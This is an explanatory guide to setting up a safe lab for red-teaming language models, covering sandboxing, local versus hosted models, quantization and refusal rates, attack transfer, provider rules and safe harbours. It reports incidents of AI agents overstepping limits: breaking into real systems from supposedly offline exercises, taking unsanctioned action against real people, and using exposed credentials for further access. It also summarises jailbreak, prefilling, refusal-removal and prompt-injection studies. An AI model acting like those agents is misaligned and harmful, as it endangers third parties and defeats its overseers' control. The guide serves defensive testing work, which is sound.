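# Building a safe lab for red-teaming language models: isolation, local models and API costs

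## What a red-teaming lab contains and what can go wrong in it

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. The name comes from US military planning exercises in which the "red team" represented the Soviet Union, according to a beginners' guide from Indicator. Computer security specialists adopted the term for simulated break-ins, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces its spread from there to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text in response to text. A red team sends a model prompts it should refuse, such as a request for help with a scam or for another customer's address.

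*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of red teaming as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled environment and together with the developer. It also reports a common criticism that many testers look only at the model and neglect the larger system around it. The programs in that system determine, for example, whether Python written by the model is actually run, so a lab has to reproduce them without connecting them to real customers, real money or the open internet.

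### The parts of a lab

The model under test is called the target model. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers set during training. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with the hardware can download and run these open-weight models. An inference server loads the model and answers requests; common ones include Ollama, llama.cpp's server and vLLM. Graphics card memory usually limits the size of model a lab can run, so people store each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantization. A model with 27 billion parameters takes about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 13.5 GB at 4 bits, plus memory for the conversation. In SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of Ollama servers open to the internet, 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations observed.

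Other developers keep their models' parameters private and sell access through a commercial API, an interface that lets a customer's program send prompts and receive replies over the internet. The provider uses an API key, a long secret string, to identify which customer to charge. It charges by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that models read and write.

An attack tool sends the test prompts and records the responses. *AI Red Team Academy*, a free online course, teaches three: garak, PyRIT and promptfoo. NVIDIA's garak is a scanner that works through ready-made sets of attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT can also carry an attack across several turns of conversation, and promptfoo reads its tests from a configuration file. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a more general testing framework. UK AISI provides over 200 prepared evaluations for it and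 a viewer for the results.

The lab also needs a way to decide whether each attack worked. This can be a list of refusal phrases, a person, or a judge model, which is a second model with scoring instructions. Finally, the logs should record the prompt, the reply, any code that ran, the score, the exact model version and the cost, because it is hard to fix a failure that nobody can reproduce.

### Agents, containers and sandboxes

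An agent is a model connected to tools, so its output can run commands or change files. To test one, a lab needs a place where those commands can run without doing damage.

The host is the physical or cloud machine that the lab runs on. The kernel is the core of the host's operating system and controls everything else that runs there. Programs must go through it to open a file or send a packet. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network. From the inside it looks like a small separate computer, but it shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. It starts more slowly and uses more memory than a container, but it isolates the code inside from the host more strongly.

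Docker is a widely used program for making containers. The user writes a short recipe ("start from Debian Linux, add Python, copy in these files"), and Docker builds an image from it. Docker can then start any number of identical containers from that image. Deleting a container discards the changes made inside it and leaves the image as it was. This suits red teaming because each test can begin from the same clean state.

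A sandbox is a container or VM that confines an agent's commands. The runner is the trusted program outside it that calls the model and sends commands in. *Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026) recommends writing down what the sandbox must enforce before choosing a product. It lists an unprivileged user in a fresh environment; caps on processor, memory, disk, running time and output; no network by default; one output folder that a person reviews; and deletion of everything afterwards. The time limit must be enforced from outside the sandbox, because code can ignore a limit set inside it.

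Egress is traffic leaving the sandbox. Some tests need it, for instance when the agent has to install a Python package. Labs usually restrict it with an allowlist, which blocks every destination except those listed. They often add a proxy, a server that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf and can refuse or log them.

### The running example

Suppose two people want to test a customer-support assistant before a shop puts it to work. The assistant answers questions about orders, and it can run Python to look things up and work out refunds. The testers have a Linux workstation with one 24 GB graphics card, and $500 for API calls. They plan to try the assistant with an open-weight model on the card and with a hosted model from a commercial provider. Their layout looks like this:

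| Part | Where it runs | What it can connect to | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tool and runner (both Inspect) | Workstation, ordinary user account | Inference server, provider's API, sandbox | API key, test prompts |
| Inference server | Workstation, using the graphics card | Nothing; it answers programs on the workstation | Parameters of the open-weight model |
| Commercial API | Provider's data centre | Outside the testers' control | Hosted model, the $500 account |
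| Sandbox | Container or VM on the workstation | Nothing | Python, a file of invented orders |
| Logs | Workstation disk, outside the sandbox | Nothing | Prompts, replies, code, scores, spending |

The judge is another model, reached through the same server or API. The sandbox has no network connection, not even to the inference server. It doesn't need one because the runner sends commands and collects output through Docker or the VM software. The API key stays with the runner, and none of the testers' own folders are visible from inside the sandbox.

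### One prompt from start to score

For example, a test prompt might have a customer ask for the refund on order 1042 and also for the names of everyone else who returned that item. The assistant should answer the question about the refund and decline to give the names.

Inspect joins the prompt to the assistant's standing instructions and a description of the Python tool, and sends the text to the inference server. The server returns a structured request with the tool's name and a few lines of code. UK AISI's *Custom Tools* explains that the model only writes this request, and that Inspect then calls the matching function and returns the result.

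That function passes the code into the sandbox, where Python opens the order file and prints some rows. The runner adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, and the model writes its reply to the customer. This one test prompt required two model calls, and a longer task can take dozens.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the runner stays outside the sandbox and controls everything that happens inside it. The functions behind the tools also run outside, and according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, only the work that a function explicitly hands over runs in the container. If a tester writes a quick tool that executes the model's Python directly, the code runs on the workstation, with the API key within reach, even though a container is available.

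The testers then score the attack. The simplest check doesn't need a judge model, because the testers invented the customers and can search the reply for their names. Harder cases soon come up. For example, the reply may contain no customer data even though the code printed every customer's row while producing it. The testers should decide before the run whether that counts as a successful attack.

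Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, measured how much such choices affect results. They took 1,040 responses that two Llama models had given under one type of attack and ran them all through eight automated evaluators from published work. The attack success rate, the share of attempts scored as successes, ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. But one evaluator rated the older model as weaker and another the newer one, partly because the second evaluator scored replies in isolation and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels came from a single person, so they are a reference point and may themselves contain errors. Wan and colleagues suggest a check that two people could manage, which is to label a small sample by hand, compare the judge's scores with those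 labels, and report the judge's prompt, version and cutoff along with the result.

Running each prompt once proves little. A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that fails the first time may succeed later, and testers have to run each one several times.

### Text on a screen and code on a machine

Without the Python tool, the order 1042 example would have ended at the first reply. The model would have returned some text, the attack tool would have stored it, and nothing else on the workstation would have changed. The text might be vile or reveal the assistant's instructions, but it has no effect until somebody acts on it. A lab for text-only tests therefore needs little more than a secure API key, private logs (they fill up with successful attacks) and a spending cap. A container is still a tidy way to install the attack tool, but the lab's safety depends little on it.

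When a program executes a model's output, an error in that output can become a wrong action. SentinelLABS makes the same distinction among the servers it surveyed. A text-only server can produce harmful content, while a server with tools can carry out privileged operations. An agent therefore needs a sandbox in addition to everything a text-only model needs, even if the model is not trying to cause harm. When UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern.

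### How a lab causes harm

Two kinds of harm can occur only if the lab runs an agent. One is that the agent acts on systems outside the lab, as happened at three well-equipped organisations in 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, for example, describes 122 runs, in 10 of which agents that had deliberately been given internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic counted seven runs in which its models broke into real systems from exercises that were supposed to be offline. These were hacking exercises, but a small lab testing a customer-support assistant can have a more ordinary accident. If somebody copies the shop's real configuration into the sandbox, including the live payment address, the assistant can issue a real refund.

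An agent can also damage the host. The investor Matt Shumer reported that an OpenAI coding agent had deleted most of the files in his home directory during a clean-up task (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*). In a statement that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux attributed a handful of such deletions to an honest mistake by the model, which tried to reuse the name of the home directory for a temporary folder and then deleted the wrong one. Most cases occurred when users had given the agent full access and switched the sandbox off.

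The lab's own software brings two more dangers, with or without an agent. The first is that outsiders can reach the model server. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on its own machine, but changing one setting opens it to the network. One of the two testers will eventually want to change it to use the graphics card from a laptop. Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelLABS and its partner Censys found 175,108 Ollama hosts that anyone on the internet could reach. Many appeared only briefly, but about 23,000 were persistent. Strangers can run their own work on such machines at the owner's expense.

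Some downloaded model files can run code when they are loaded. They use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can include instructions for Python to execute. *AI Red Team Academy* has students build a file that does this as an exercise. In the running example, a tester who downloads an obscure "uncensored" model in this format and loads it outside the sandbox has run a stranger's program under their own user account before sending any prompts.

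The remaining harms concern keys, money and accounts. Secrets leak when a tester leaves them where an agent or an outsider can read them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents under test found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to gain further access. On the workstation, if the API key is stored in the sandbox's settings, an agent that prints those settings while debugging copies the key into the log and into the next request to the provider.

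An unattended script can run up a large API bill within minutes. *Lab Setup and Environmental Safety*, a chapter of an online handbook, describes a researcher who spent $2,500 in 15 minutes because a script kept retrying its own requests. The chapter gives no source for the story, so it is best treated as an illustration, but this kind of fault is ordinary enough. At that rate, the testers' $500 would last three minutes.

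Finally, the provider may close the account. Indicator warns that people who red-team a service without the developer's knowledge may lose access to it. A few thousand hostile prompts from one key look much like abuse to the provider. If the shop's live assistant uses the same account, it stops working too.

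## Choosing between a local model and a commercial API

Red-teamers need to test the system their organization intends to deploy, whether that is an open-weight model it runs itself or a hosted model it pays for, because tests of one don't show how the other behaves. A commercial provider can cut off a customer who sends hostile prompts, which can't happen with a model running on the testers' own graphics card.

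### What each kind of test measures

Testers who run a model on the workstation control everything that shapes its replies: its parameters, its system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions), the randomness of its sampling, and the software that turns a conversation into tokens. If the model outputs a customer's address, they can inspect and change whatever caused it.

The provider of a commercial API may add hidden instructions, run a classifier (a program that labels text as acceptable or not) over prompts and replies, or pass a request to a different model. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes OpenAI's account of a hacking test it ran "without production classifiers". Paying customers normally face those classifiers, so the same model can behave differently for them. When Willison asked Anthropic's Claude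 Fable 5 to proofread the article, the service forced a switch to a less capable model.

The logs should therefore distinguish between a refusal written by the target model, a block or error from the service, and an answer from another model. A tester who records all three as refusals will wrongly attribute a filter's blocks to the target model.

Providers also look for patterns across an account. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Almost all of a red team's traffic looks like this. If the provider restricts the account halfway through a run, the earlier and later results won't be comparable because the service will have changed.

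Faults in the shop's own code carry over best from a local model to a hosted one. If the function that looks up orders returns every buyer of an item, whoever is asking, testing with a local model will expose that fault, and it will still be there after the testers switch to a hosted model. A scoring rule that misses leaked names will miss them on the API too. Refusal rates don't carry over, because they depend on the model and its instructions. An attack prompt that succeeds locally is worth trying on the hosted model, but the experiments described below suggest it is unlikely to work against the strongest ones. Some local attacks aren't available to the shop's customers, who can't edit the model's parameters or write the opening words of its reply.

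### Whether a quantized model refuses as much as the original

A local model will usually be a quantized copy, so testers also need to know whether it refuses what the original refuses. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of roughly 7 billion parameters or fewer. The formats included seven quantization levels of GGUF, the file type that llama.cpp reads, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar measured how often each copy refused harmful requests and how good its ordinary text was.

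In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, refusal rates fell by about 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, whose main quality score rose by 8, so someone who checked only its text quality would have approved it.

Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format, did much better. By the judge model's labels, it changed the refusal rate by at most 2.73 percentage points in any of the six models, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies on the full set of safety checks. No human labelled the replies. A second judge model relabelled 11,470 of them, and its labels matched the first judge's on about 90%. The relabelling didn't change the verdict on any of the dangerous copies.

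Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked more closely at three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and registered the main tests in advance. Kaya gave each original and its copies the same prompts and counted how many outcomes changed. On 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), the original Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time and the standard 4-bit copy 34.8%. Of these prompts, 54 worked only on the original and 13 only on the copy. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was no better at recognising harm.

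Qwen2.5 3B shifted in the opposite direction, in a different test. Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for the model, a technique called prefilling, and measured how often it continued into harmful content. By the judge model's labels, the original did so on 18.0% of 562 requests and the 4-bit copy on 24.2%. By human labels on a sample, the increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

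Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Rounding a parameter to one of sixteen values introduces a small error. When Kaya shuffled these errors among the parameters or replaced them with random noise of equal size, the average effect was close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed the refusal rate almost in proportion, and reversing their sign reversed the effect. The result therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding that a conversion program produces, so two 4-bit files of the same model can behave differently. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5, but another format with the same number of bits per parameter shifted Qwen2.5.

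In both studies, Q4_K_M was the safer choice among 4-bit formats, which helps a lab built on llama.cpp. But neither study included a model close to 27 billion parameters, the largest size the two testers might fit on their card.

A single prompt that works on a quantized copy but fails on the original is not evidence that quantization weakened the model. Kaya's 8-bit copies refused about as often as the originals, yet the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. Responses also become less consistent as temperature, the setting that controls randomness, increases. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B flipped between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

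The right test depends on what the testers want to claim. If the shop will deploy this exact file, they should test it, and the original hardly matters. If they want to make a claim about the model as its developer published it, they should run the same prompts on a 16-bit or 8-bit version and compare the totals. Kaya needed hundreds of prompts to establish a 10-point shift. A comparison with 50 would detect only losses about as large as Kadadekar's worst cases.

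### Whether attacks built on open models work on closed ones

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that odd-looking strings of text, computed to attack open models, also worked on closed ones. That result encouraged people to develop attacks locally, but the models tested are long out of date, and in newer experiments attacks transfer much less consistently.

The most relevant evidence for a shop assistant is in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as a product review or an email. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

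Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. By contrast, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough to beat a weak model, whereas an attack that beats a robust one exploits something more basic in how models follow instructions. Competitors could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Newer models have since replaced the Claude models tested.

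People working directly on Opus 4.5 found at least 44 successful attacks, so the 0% figure doesn't mean the model was safe. If a batch of locally developed attacks fails on the API, testers learn something about those attacks but rather little about the hosted model.

An apparently successful attack also needs checking against the model's compliance rate without the attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack image tuned on a 7-billion-parameter open model and then tried on two commercial ones. GPT-5 complied with 26% of the harmful requests with the image and 24% without it, so the image made little difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 20% with the image and 30% without it.

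In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report higher transfer for text. They trained one model to write attack prompts, strengthened the prompts with a search on Qwen2.5 14B, and sent the results to other models. The average success rate was 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 60.6% on the open-weight Qwen3.5 9B. Wu and colleagues give no rate for the closed models on the same prompts before the search, so it is unclear how much the local work contributed. Of their two search methods, the one that generally did better when they attacked a model directly did worse on every model they transferred attacks to. Testers who send the API only the prompts that worked best locally may therefore miss others that would work better on the commercial model.

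The choice of local model may affect how well attacks transfer to the hosted one. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers 380 pairs drawn from 20 open-weight models. Attacks transferred best when they were strong and the two models represented text in similar ways internally, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Practising on an open model from the same company as the hosted one may not help much, because nobody outside the provider can measure a closed model's internals and a shared maker is only a weak clue to them. In JailBound, attacks built on one Qwen model succeeded 41.9% of the time on a smaller Qwen from the same generation and 41.2% on a Llama of similar size.

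### Privacy and fixed versions

A local test keeps its data on the workstation. This mattered to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, when it investigated a break-in in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attacker's logs to hosted models for analysis. The requests contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) adds that Hugging Face's longer report of 27 July names Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

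A small lab's judge model can cause the same problem. A hosted judge receives every attack and every harmful reply, and it may refuse to score them or trigger a content filter. A local judge avoids this and keeps the most harmful material off the provider's servers.

Data retention varies by provider and model. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Its Responses API also stores each response for at least 30 days by default. Customers can turn this storage off in the request, but that doesn't affect the abuse logs. They can also apply for zero data retention, which stops OpenAI from keeping prompts and replies after it processes a request, but two people with $500 shouldn't count on getting it. Axios reports that Anthropic requires 30-day retention for business customers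 who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic says it would otherwise miss some attacks that are spread over several requests.

The customers in the running example are invented, so a provider's logs would hold little more than the shop's instructions and the attack prompts. This is a good reason to keep real orders out of the tests, even when one would be more convincing.

Local models also make it easier to repeat a test, because a downloaded file stays the same until somebody replaces it. Kaya switched off random sampling, regenerated 100 replies from each of two models, and got identical text every time. Replies are repeatable only with the same file and software. The 8-bit copies matched the original word for word on 7% to 35% of prompts.

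A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. OpenAI lists many of its models as dated snapshots, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and others, such as gpt-6-astra, without a date. A dated snapshot is better for a test that somebody may want to repeat, but the provider can still change the filters around the model without changing its name, so testers should log the date of every run along with the model version. OpenAI also shut down its entire Videos API in September 2026, so nobody can now repeat a test of it.

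### Internals, speed and capability

Testers who have a model's parameters on disk can read and alter the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers have found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in those numbers. Kaya removed that direction from a copy of each model and used the copies to generate the compliant openings for the prefilling test. This access helps explain why a model stops refusing, but it is less useful for judging whether a customer could cause that through the shop's chat window.

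A local model on one graphics card can handle only a few long conversations at once, while a provider can answer many in parallel, up to the account's rate limit. But the card can run all night without adding to the API bill, which suits the early stage, when most prompts are bad.

The best open models are close in capability to the best closed ones. Fortune (2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2, an open model released in mid-June, was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's snapshot of GPT-5.5 is dated 23 April, so by that account the open model was about two months behind. OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models. The gap is much wider for a small lab, however, because GLM-5.2 is far too big for a 24 GB graphics card.

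The capability gap between local and hosted models matters most when the target is an agent. A weak model acting as a refund agent may fail to leak the names on an order because it can't write working Python to find them. The testers would then log a safe result, even though a more capable hosted model might complete the same request. They should check that the local model can handle ordinary refunds before treating a failed attack as evidence of safety.

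### What the providers allow

Hostile prompts sent to a commercial API are subject to the provider's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". A passage about training other models permits model evaluation and benchmarking. OpenAI may also grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, sometimes with written terms.

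The policies don't define unsolicited testing, so it is unclear whether the ban covers the two testers' work. Trying to get weapon instructions from the assistant tests OpenAI's safeguards, which fits the wording of the ban. Asking it for another customer's name tests the shop's rule and code, and looks much more like ordinary evaluation of one's own product. A cautious team would keep the first kind of test on the local model and ask OpenAI in writing about the second. Child sexual abuse material belongs in neither place, because no test of a shop assistant needs it, and OpenAI reports apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

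OpenAI also forbids customers from using its models' outputs, including outputs from evaluations, to train a model meant as a substitute for its own. This rule would probably prevent the shop from later saving money by training the local model on the hosted model's best logged replies.

Anthropic permits security research on systems that the user owns or has the owner's permission to test, and within authorised bug bounty programmes. This permission covers using Claude to probe other computer systems, but it doesn't clearly cover attacks on Claude itself, which Anthropic owns even when a shop owns the assistant built on it. Researchers whose work would trigger Anthropic's cybersecurity filters can apply for adjusted access through its Cyber Verification Program, though this would be of little use for a test about refunds and customer names.

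The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI rules likewise banned circumventing safety filters but allowed for exceptions on educational or scientific grounds. Anyone planning to test Gemini should read the current version first.

Enforcement is partly automatic. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes classifiers and reasoning models that search for violations, sometimes followed by human review. OpenAI considers how serious a violation is and whether it is a repeat, so running each attack five times may count against a tester. It can warn a user, limit access or close the account, and the user can appeal. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, lists similar options for Anthropic: warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination.

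Competitions are another authorised way to attack commercial models. UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe, so participants had the companies' permission and competed for a share of $40,000. The organisers intend to repeat it. A competition is a good place to learn which attacks work on current models, but it can't show how a particular shop's assistant behaves.

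### The argument over safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people who follow agreed rules. For red-teamers, it could mean that a provider promises not to sue people who test in good faith and report the results responsibly, or not to suspend their accounts. Several hundred researchers and other supporters asked AI companies for both protections in an open letter in 2024.

The best argument for safe harbours is that they protect researchers' independence. When a company decides case by case who may test its safeguards, the people most likely to publish an embarrassing result need that company's permission. A large university can negotiate an exception and pay a lawyer to read it, but two people with a workstation will probably avoid the subject, leaving flaws they might have found for somebody less scrupulous to exploit.

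The best argument against them is that providers can't easily tell who is acting in good faith. Hugging Face was a well-known company dealing with a real emergency, and it still couldn't get its work past the filters. That episode supports both sides, because the filters blocked legitimate work, but a provider that lifted them for anyone claiming to be an investigator would also lift them for attackers. Exempting researchers' accounts from monitoring would also weaken the defence that Anthropic gives as its reason for keeping logs. And a provider can waive only its own complaints, so it can't protect a tester whose agent breaks into somebody else's server.

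The case for a provider promising not to sue testers is strong. The promise would do little to weaken security, since the provider could still filter prompts and block traffic. A promise not to suspend accounts is riskier, and would need some way of checking who the testers are and what they plan to do. If the provider did the checking, it would again be choosing its own critics. An outside body could do it instead, if providers agreed to accept its decisions.

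### An order of work for the two testers

Developing attacks locally and confirming a selection on the API makes sense for the shop's assistant. The testers begin with ordinary customer questions to check that the local model can use the Python tool. Then they might write 200 attack prompts, run each one five times, and repair the shop's code as faults appear. Many of the most useful findings will come at this stage and will apply whichever model the shop chooses.

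Next they pick about 40 prompts for the hosted model. Fifteen could be the attacks that succeeded most often on the local model, and another 15 could be attacks that succeeded only occasionally, given what JailBound found about the attacks that work best locally. The last ten should be plain requests for the same forbidden information. If the hosted model gives out names as often for the plain requests as for the attacks, the attacks have not made it more likely to disclose them. Running each prompt five times makes 200 conversations, or at least 400 model calls if each conversation uses the tool once.

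Before sending anything, they remove prompts aimed at the provider's own safeguards, choose a dated model version if there is one, and use an account that the shop's live services don't depend on. If all 30 attacks fail, they should still spend part of the budget writing new ones against the hosted model and revising each attempt based on its replies. In the competition, attacks carried over from Qwen3 VL failed against Opus 4.5, but the people who beat it were able to revise their attacks this way.

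## Deciding how much isolation a test needs

The two testers will try the shop's assistant first with a local model and then with a hosted one. Either way, the Python code the assistant writes runs on their workstation, so they have to decide in advance what that code can access. UK AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, an open guide to building evaluation systems, recommends matching isolation to the risk of the work. Too little endangers the host or other people, while too much wastes time and can break the task, so that the model fails for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

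### Tools, host and network

The sandboxing protocol that UK AISI published with its Inspect toolkit divides isolation into three axes:

- **Tooling** limits which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code.
- **Host** isolation stops the model's code from escaping to the machine underneath or compromising it.
- **Network** isolation controls the model's connections to other systems, including the internet.

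Strong isolation on one axis doesn't make up for weak isolation on another. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the workstation well but barely protects anyone else.

Each axis has numbered levels, which combine into codes such as T0.H2.N2. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, used that code when they compared five sandbox products. They take it to mean a single operator, an actively hostile program in the sandbox and no network egress. The operator trusts the machine but not the code, which might be Python written by an AI agent. This closely resembles the testers' situation. However, "single operator" is an odd reading of T0, because UK AISI's tooling axis concerns what the model can use, not who shares the machine. A small lab can avoid such confusion by describing its settings in words.

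| Test | Tooling | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only prompts | No tools | No sandbox needed | Only the attack tool connects to the model |
| Refund assistant | Python | Container at least; VM for riskier prompts or models | None |
| Hacking exercise | Command line and security tools | VM on a machine that holds nothing else of value | Practice targets only |

A text-only test can gain other capabilities without anyone noticing, because some providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, outside the control of the lab's sandbox. *Isolation Levels*, part of the manual for an evaluation platform built by the AI-testing research group METR, advises treating any such tool as network access. Inspect's own web search tool also works outside the sandbox, so cutting off the container's network doesn't disable it.

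The refund assistant's only tool is Python, which can do nearly anything the sandbox permits. The shop could replace it with a function that takes an order number and returns the refund due. That would be much safer, and the testers might well recommend it, but they would then be testing a different product. As long as the assistant has Python, the host and network settings have to provide most of the protection.

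A container is enough for ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. But red-teamers also provoke hostile behaviour. A tester posing as a customer might persuade the assistant to explore the machine it runs on, and how hostile the resulting code is depends on the tester's prompts. UK AISI warns against relying on an unprivileged user account inside a container to restrain an adversarial model, since a capable one may gain full administrator rights there. The testers should therefore use a VM for prompts that invite the model to attack its surroundings, and probably for any test with a leading hosted model.

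A hacking exercise requires the agent to break into computers. For high-risk evaluations of this kind, UK AISI offers a plugin for Proxmox, a program that manages virtual machines. The agent needs to connect to its practice targets, but these can be on a network with no route to the internet. Two people whose only workstation holds their own files should use a separate machine or leave such exercises to somebody else.

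### Questions to settle before a run

UK AISI leaves the choice of settings to a discussion, case by case, between a senior person who is responsible for the evaluation and the technical leads. In a two-person lab, one tester can propose the settings and the other can look for faults in them. They could work through five questions:

1. **Does any program act on the model's output?** If not, the test needs no sandbox. The refund assistant runs Python, so they continue.
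2. **What could the code damage, by mistake or on purpose?** The answer determines whether a container is enough. It also determines what goes into the sandbox, because invented orders are no loss if the model deletes or leaks them.
3. **Which connections does the task need?** The testers start with none. For each one they add, they record the destination, the reason and whether data can leave through it. If the assistant only needs a Python package, they can install it in the image beforehand and leave the network off.
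4. **Can the model finish the task with what it has?** One tester should work out an ordinary refund by hand inside the finished sandbox.
5. **What would change these answers?** A more capable model, a new tool or real data should send the testers back to the start.

METR's platform, Hawk, has two preset isolation levels. At "strict", the sandbox runs without special privileges on a hardened runtime such as gVisor, which keeps its code off the host's kernel. It can reach only the destinations named by the person launching the evaluation. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's files set what it can reach. METR recommends strict for every evaluation that can run that way. If Hawk can't apply one of the strict controls, it does not start the run.

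This is a sensible default for a small lab too. Testers can loosen settings that are too tight, because something usually stops working, but they have no reason to check settings that are too loose, because everything works. Tight settings can distort the results, though. In Hawk, a destination missing from the allowed list appears only as a failed connection during the test. A refund assistant that can't open the order file will look safe, as will one too weak to write working Python.

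### Keeping keys and model calls outside the sandbox

At every level of isolation, the runner should hold the API key and call the model, as in the testers' layout, and the sandbox should contain neither the key nor the model's address. Then, whatever commands the model issues, there is no key in the sandbox for its code to steal and no model server for it to call.

In Inspect, the tools, the agent's control loop and the scorers all run outside the sandbox. This separation helps only if the testers select a real sandbox, because Inspect's "local" option uses the workstation's own file system and provides no isolation.

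Hawk, which runs evaluations with Inspect, applies the rule more strictly. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, even the runner has no provider key. It sends model requests to an internal gateway and identifies itself with a short-lived token. The sandbox doesn't have the gateway's address, and Hawk rejects any evaluation whose configuration sets an API key.

Withholding the address is useful even when there is no key to protect. The inference server on the testers' workstation will probably accept requests from any program that can reach it, without a password. If the assistant's code could reach the server, it could send its own prompts to the model, and Inspect wouldn't log them. It could also keep the graphics card busy.

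Some tasks require a credential, for example to download from a private code repository. Hawk can keep the credential in a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy adds it to approved requests as they leave. The agent can then use the repository without reading the credential, though METR warns that a website that repeats a request's details in its reply would reveal it.

The separation depends on the runner treating everything that comes back from the sandbox as data. UK AISI is considering whether future agents might use injection attacks to reach Inspect's own Python code from inside the sandbox. A small lab could create a simpler version of this problem by accident. If the assistant saves its refund calculations as a pickle file and a tester's scorer loads it on the workstation, any code in the file runs on the same machine that holds the API key. A scorer should read plain text or run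 inside the sandbox.

### Where attack tools and BlackIce belong

Attack tools such as garak and PyRIT need a connection to the target model, and often its API key, so they belong on the runner's side. They are easy to misplace because many people install them in a container, which looks like a sandbox.

In *BLACKICE*, Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald describe BlackIce, a toolkit from Databricks' AI red team that bundles 14 open-source tools, including garak, PyRIT and promptfoo, in a single Docker image. They took the idea from Kali Linux, a version of Linux with a large collection of security tools. AI testing tools often need conflicting versions of the same Python packages, so BlackIce gives most of its tools a separate environment inside the image. It also fixes the version of each tool so that two teams can run the same software.

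The container therefore solves an installation problem. Kaplan and colleagues don't present it as a way to confine an agent's commands, and it would do that poorly, because anything running in it may be able to read the tools' keys. The testers need a second container or a VM to run the assistant's Python.

If they add garak from BlackIce to their lab, it sends prompts to the assistant as a customer would. The assistant's program then calls the model and passes any Python to the sandbox. Inspect is best run directly on the workstation, outside BlackIce, because it has to start and stop the sandboxes. To do that from inside a container, it would need control of Docker, which amounts to control of the host.

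BlackIce also puts software from more than a dozen projects in the same place as the testers' API key. Using a separate key with a low spending limit would reduce the damage if one of those projects was faulty or malicious.

### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

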